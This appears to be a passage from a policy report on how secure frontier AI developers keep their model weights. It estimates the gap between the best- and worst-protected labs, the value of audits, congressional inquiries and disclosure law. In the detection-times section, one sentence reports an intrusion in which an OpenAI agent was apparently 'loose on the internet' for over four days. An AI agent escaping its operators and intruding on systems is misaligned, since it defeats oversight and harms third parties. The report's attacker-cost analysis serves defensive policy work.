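If the best developer is at SL3 and the worst at SL2, a thief who targets the worst needs a tenth of the budget and a thirtieth of the labour. The attackers who benefit are criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups and the weaker company's own staff. Staff need hardly any of the money or labour in the table, because a login and a motive may be enough.

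If the worst developer is at SL1 instead, the attacker's budget falls by a factor of 1,000 and the labour by a factor of 1,200. Individual professional hackers and opportunistic gangs then also fall within the gap. They far outnumber the syndicates with $1 million to spend on one target, and they are among the attackers who gain most from AI models that can hack. RAND says that SL1 is not reliable against "all but the most trivial attackers".

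If the best-protected developer is only at SL2 and the worst-protected is at SL1, syndicates can probably steal from both, and the difference is that lone hackers can also steal from the weaker one. In the worked example, this combination has a probability of almost 16 per cent.

If the best-protected developer is at SL3, a standard operation by a leading cyber power would probably succeed against any frontier developer, given time, whether the gap is one level or several. The size of the gap affects how much effort the theft takes. Against a company at SL1, an intelligence agency could assign one hacker for a few weeks and keep its hundred-person team for a better-defended target.

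## Observations that would narrow the estimate most

Evidence about a developer's security ranges from a full audit to a former employee's memories, and much of it would hardly change the estimate. In the worked example, the probability of a gap of two or more levels is 31.5 per cent. The most useful observation to seek next is the one that would, on average, move that probability closest to either 0 or 100 per cent.

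### How much one fact is worth

The value of an observation is the uncertainty an assessor can expect it to remove. Variance is a convenient measure of uncertainty for a yes-or-no question. If the answer is yes with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at even odds. For the question of whether the gap is two or more levels, the variance is 0.315 × 0.685, or about 0.216.

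Suppose the assessor could learn the true level of one developer, either the best or the worst.

| What the assessor learns | Chance of learning this | Chance of a gap of two or more, given this | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst is at SL1 | 45% | 65% | 0.2275 |
| Worst is at SL2 | 45% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| Worst is at SL3 | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Best is at SL2 | 35% | 0% | 0 |
| Best is at SL3 | 60% | 45% | 0.2475 |
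| Best is at SL4 | 5% | 90% | 0.09 |

The expected variance after an observation is the sum of each possible variance multiplied by its probability. For the worst developer it is 0.45 × 0.2275 + 0.45 × 0.0475, or 0.124. For the best developer it is 0.60 × 0.2475 + 0.05 × 0.09, or 0.153. Learning the worst developer's level therefore removes 43 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 29 per cent for the best developer's level.

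A result can still leave the assessor less certain. If the worst developer is at SL1, the variance rises slightly, from 0.216 to 0.2275, because the chance of a two-level gap moves from about a third to about two thirds. The obvious next check is then the best developer's level. If the worst developer is at SL2, the chance of a two-level gap is only 5 per cent and the assessor can reasonably stop.

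Leaving SL4 aside, a two-level gap requires the best developer to be at SL3 and the worst to be at SL1. It makes sense to check the less likely condition first, because it is more likely to fail and so rule out a two-level gap. In the example, the less likely condition is that the worst developer is at SL1 (45 per cent against 60). The order reverses once that probability rises above a threshold just under 60 per cent. With the pessimistic figure of 74 per cent for the Chinese start-ups, learning the worst developer's level leaves a variance of 0.178, while learning the best developer's level leaves only 0.118.

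An assessor only needs to know whether the worst developer is at SL1, not its exact level. Knowing this also leaves a variance of about 0.124, and it is much cheaper to test than SL3 because testers would only have to imitate a lone professional hacker, not a crime syndicate. If such a tester gets in 60 per cent of the time at SL1 and 20 per cent of the time at SL2 or above, three independent failures would lower the chance that the developer is at SL1 from 45 to 9 per cent.

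Nobody knows which developer has the weakest security. Finding one company at SL1 would settle the level of the worst-protected developer, but finding that a company is above SL1 rules out only that company. In the earlier illustration, each of the three Chinese start-ups had a 10 per cent chance of being at SL1, and the other companies together had a 25 per cent chance. A perfect audit of one start-up would then remove only about 6 per cent of the variance. Narrowing the estimate much further would mostly depend on checking every company that could plausibly be the worst protected.

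Real observations are also imperfect. In the next table, we assume that an observation about the worst developer separates SL1 from the higher levels with the accuracy shown.

| Accuracy | Expected variance left | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.124 | 43% |
| 90% | 0.157 | 27% |
| 75% | 0.193 | 11% |
| 60% | 0.212 | 2% |

A clue's value falls much faster than its accuracy. Six independent clues that are each 60 per cent accurate would all have to agree to outweigh one that is 90 per cent accurate, and clues about the same company are rarely independent.

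### Five kinds of evidence

The five observations below are in order of probable value, starting with the most informative, an audit with attack testing and internal access. The descriptions are what an assessor could reasonably expect at each level, and real companies will match them less neatly.

| Evidence | At SL1 | At SL2 | At SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with attack testing | One hired hacker reaches the weights within weeks | The lone hacker fails, but a ten-person team or a tester with a researcher's login succeeds | The team and the tester with a login usually fail |
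| Statement of which attackers the company claims to stop | Names no attacker, or offers only general assurances | Claims opportunistic outsiders and leaves out insiders | Claims syndicates and insiders, and describes the controls for each |
| Incident reports with detection times | Outsiders find problems after weeks or months | Staff find most problems within days | Monitoring raises an alarm within hours, and a second barrier holds |
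| Staffing figures | Nobody on duty at night; most researchers can copy weights | Constant cover; hundreds can copy weights | Constant cover and an insider-risk team; few people can copy weights |
| Former employees' accounts | Weights on laptops, shared passwords | Weights on servers, but one person could copy them | Colleagues questioned and sometimes refused requests for access |

An audit could mislead if the company chose what the auditors saw. Testers who spend a month attacking the flagship model's servers will miss a copy in a partner's data centre. The company may also fix the flaws before the auditor publishes, and its placement would then be right for that date but would be weak evidence of its security between audits. In China, licensed firms already assess important systems under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, so they could do the audits. But the results go to the company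 and the police, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to give a foreign team access to its weights.

A company can easily write a statement naming the attackers it defends against, and the statement could be false. Such a statement is useful for the attackers it excludes and the evidence included. Anthropic's admission that it leaves out sophisticated insiders affected its placement more than most of its listed controls did. Of the five observations, this would be the easiest to get from a Chinese developer, because a page in Chinese would be enough and Z.ai has already promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights, though a statement from Z.ai that named no attackers would be of very little use.

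Detection times are harder to fake when outsiders know some of the dates. In the Hugging Face case, the platform announced the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. Rep. Greg Casar says OpenAI's agent had been loose on the internet for more than four days. A useful report would give the times when the problem began, when someone noticed it, and when the company shut it down, along with who noticed it. As with all incident reports, a company with good monitoring has more to report. Outsiders can't get most such reports from Chinese developers because of China's disclosure rules.

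A count of staff with access to a model is useful only if the company defines access. Someone who can send questions to an unreleased model is a much smaller risk than someone who can copy its weights, and a company could be counting either group. Job advertisements give a rough idea of the size of a Chinese developer's security team, but not of how many researchers can reach the weights.

Former employees can say whether people followed the security rules, which policy documents don't show. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, they saw only part of the company, and some may be biased by a grudge or by shares they own in it. Two people from different teams who independently describe the same practice are much stronger evidence than one. In China, travel limits and the risk of prosecution make such accounts rare, and anonymous posts on Chinese forums are hard to check.

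Nearly every published placement already puts the leaders below SL4, so another expert's opinion that states can steal American weights would add almost nothing. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, gave one such opinion, which is probably right, at a congressional hearing in April 2026. He said "We are not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decides to steal them, according to the Select Committee on the CCP Democrats.

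### Audits and their four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed plan for such audits and has contributors from more than two dozen organisations. It proposes that outside auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims, and it sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4).

An assurance level describes how much to trust the auditor's conclusion, whereas a security level describes how well the company is protected. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company is at SL1.

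| Level | Length | Rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems, incident records, interviews across the company | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
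| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, given investment in protecting companies' secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if funding came soon.

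AAL-1 audits are nearly useless for estimating a company's security level, because the auditors mostly test what a model will do for a user and take the company's word for much of the rest. AAL-2 is the first level that Brundage and colleagues expect to catch basic failures of security controls and differences between policy and practice. That is probably enough to tell SL1 from SL2, so one AAL-2 audit of each plausible laggard would provide most of the value in the worked example. Being confident that a company is at SL3 would require a more thorough audit, because an auditor who samples a few systems may miss the one that a bribed employee would use.

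An AAL-2 audit also needs to cover attacks against networks, buildings and staff, because a placement depends on them and the proposal's attack testing concentrates on models and their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that an established industry of penetration testers (people whom companies hire to break in) already does this work, and they want the lead auditor to see its findings. Imitating a full syndicate operation, with its budget of up to $1 million, could cost as much as the rest of the audit.

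The proposal describes two mistakes that could easily distort a placement. An auditor may examine the safest system and miss a riskier one, such as an internal research model or a copy in a customer's data centre. Or the auditor may find strong protection around the public product and assume that the weights are stored just as securely. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the whole company. They also want conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, and they recommend deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as security once or twice a year.

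Companies usually pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The proposal suggests disclosing financial ties, limiting the movement of people between auditors and developers, and finding new ways of paying auditors. These safeguards matter most for a company near a boundary between levels, where slight leniency could change the published result.

### Who would have to take part

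A voluntary audit has a selection problem, since the worst-protected developer has the least reason to agree to one. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) examined seven US security regimes, including ones for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and set out four options for AI.

| Option | Who takes part | How anyone checks | RAND's rating for likely compliance |
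|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | Audits, inspections, government penetration tests, incident and whistleblower reports | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want government business | Outside auditors, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Volunteers | Outside auditors, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Medium-low |
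| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | No common system | Low |

Government enforcement is by far the best of these options for estimating the gap, because it covers the worst-protected developers and includes attack tests by people who work for neither the company nor its auditor. It would also put the heaviest burden on industry, which Mitch and colleagues count against it. A scheme tied to federal contracts might examine OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI closely but miss a developer that sells only to consumers.

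A company's refusal to be audited would also be informative, but only weakly. Some companies would refuse because they are badly protected, and others because they distrust the auditor or want to avoid the cost. If 60 per cent of companies at SL1 and 40 per cent of better-protected ones would refuse, a company's response would correctly indicate whether it is at SL1 60 per cent of the time, which would reduce the variance of the estimate by about 2 per cent. None of the American options would require DeepSeek or Moonshot to open its research clusters in China. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 could eventually verify a safety and security agreement between the United States and China, but no such agreement exists and they consider that level infeasible today.

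### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress have already asked for several of the most useful facts. In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. According to Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), they asked how many people have privileged access to weights and how that number has changed. Dean had to assume a figure of 1,000 and based the placement of OpenAI and Anthropic on it. The senators also asked whether each company believes it can robustly protect its weights from Chinese attackers, and whether it would tell the government about a theft. The deadline was 26 May, and no company is known to have published its answers.

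In the autumn Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by hostile actors to steal model weights and details of current safeguards, according to CFi.CN's *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site. No public replies to the letter are known.

Khanna's first question could produce misleading answers. A company that reports 40 attempts may be targeted more often than one that reports three, or it may be better at detecting attempts. The count would be much more useful if the company also said how it noticed each attempt and how far the attacker got. An answer of "none" from a frontier developer should worry an assessor, given the interest that states and rivals have shown. The second question matters more for xAI and Meta, which have published very little about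 their controls, than for Anthropic. The letter could help identify a Western laggard, but it leaves out Mistral and every Chinese developer.

Experience suggests that letters alone get partial answers. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but neither provided all the information requested, according to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). A company that doesn't answer a congressman's letter faces little beyond criticism. A committee could go further and subpoena the figures, or take them in a closed session and publish only ranges.

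### What the law already requires

Brundage and colleagues consider four kinds of risk. Information security, which includes weight security, is the only one that company policies, the California and New York laws and the EU code of practice all cover fully. But this coverage may not give outsiders facts they can use.

California's disclosure law, SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they secure unreleased weights. This exempts smaller developers, which may well have the weakest security. Companies that do publish may remove details to protect their security. The law also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A spy agency could therefore copy a model and study it without triggering a report.

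The EU code is more useful on both points. The security goal it requires from signatories is close to the second item in the ranking. Signatories also have to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it, so the office receives some of the evidence that an outside assessor lacks. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories in August 2025.

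The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would create a similar channel in the United States. According to a page from Representative Ted Lieu, the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to report security breaches to the Commerce Department. If it passed, officials could compare detection times across companies for the first time.

### Would published placements help thieves?

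The obvious objection to publishing placements is that they would show thieves which developer is the weakest, which thieves now have to guess. Suppose ten developers have equally good models and one of them is at SL1. Thieves who pick a target at random have a 10 per cent chance of choosing that developer. If an auditor publishes a list of eight developers that passed an SL2 test, only two remain, and the chance rises to 50 per cent.

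The objection applies less to states. An intelligence agency has the resources to probe all ten companies, and a standard state operation would probably succeed against SL3 security anyway. A published ranking could significantly help gangs and lone hackers, who can't investigate every target. A list of missing controls would help them even more, because they could use it to plan an attack as well as choose a target.

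One reply is to keep audits confidential and publish only a pass or fail. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. This approach hides which controls are missing, but it still points to the companies without a pass, as the example of the eight passes shows. Some of those companies may have declined the audit for other reasons, which makes the poorly protected ones slightly harder to identify.

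Delaying publication would help more. The auditor could give a company that fails the audit six months to fix the problem before publishing anything, as security researchers often do with software makers. The RAND options include both corrective action plans and public disclosure of noncompliance, so a regulator could reserve disclosure for companies that miss the deadline. The threat of publication would push weaker companies to improve, and thieves would mostly learn about a weakness after it had been fixed. Six months is enough to add a missing scanner or fix a badly configured network, but not to rebuild a data centre, so the hardware controls at SL4 would need a much longer delay.

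To measure the gap, an auditor need not name anyone. A statement that "at least one of the ten developers failed the SL2 test, and at least three passed the SL3 test" would establish a gap of two levels or more, as reliably as the tests allow. A gang choosing at random would still have only a 10 per cent chance of picking the weak company. With so few developers, thieves could guess better by also considering each company's reputation, so anonymity is imperfect protection. The statement would still be worth publishing, because the public would learn the size of the gap while thieves would learn very little they could use.

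The full results would list the weaknesses of every frontier developer, so whoever held them would be a target for theft. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that separate teams examine separate areas. An auditor comparing developers could store only the final security levels centrally and leave each company's evidence with that company.
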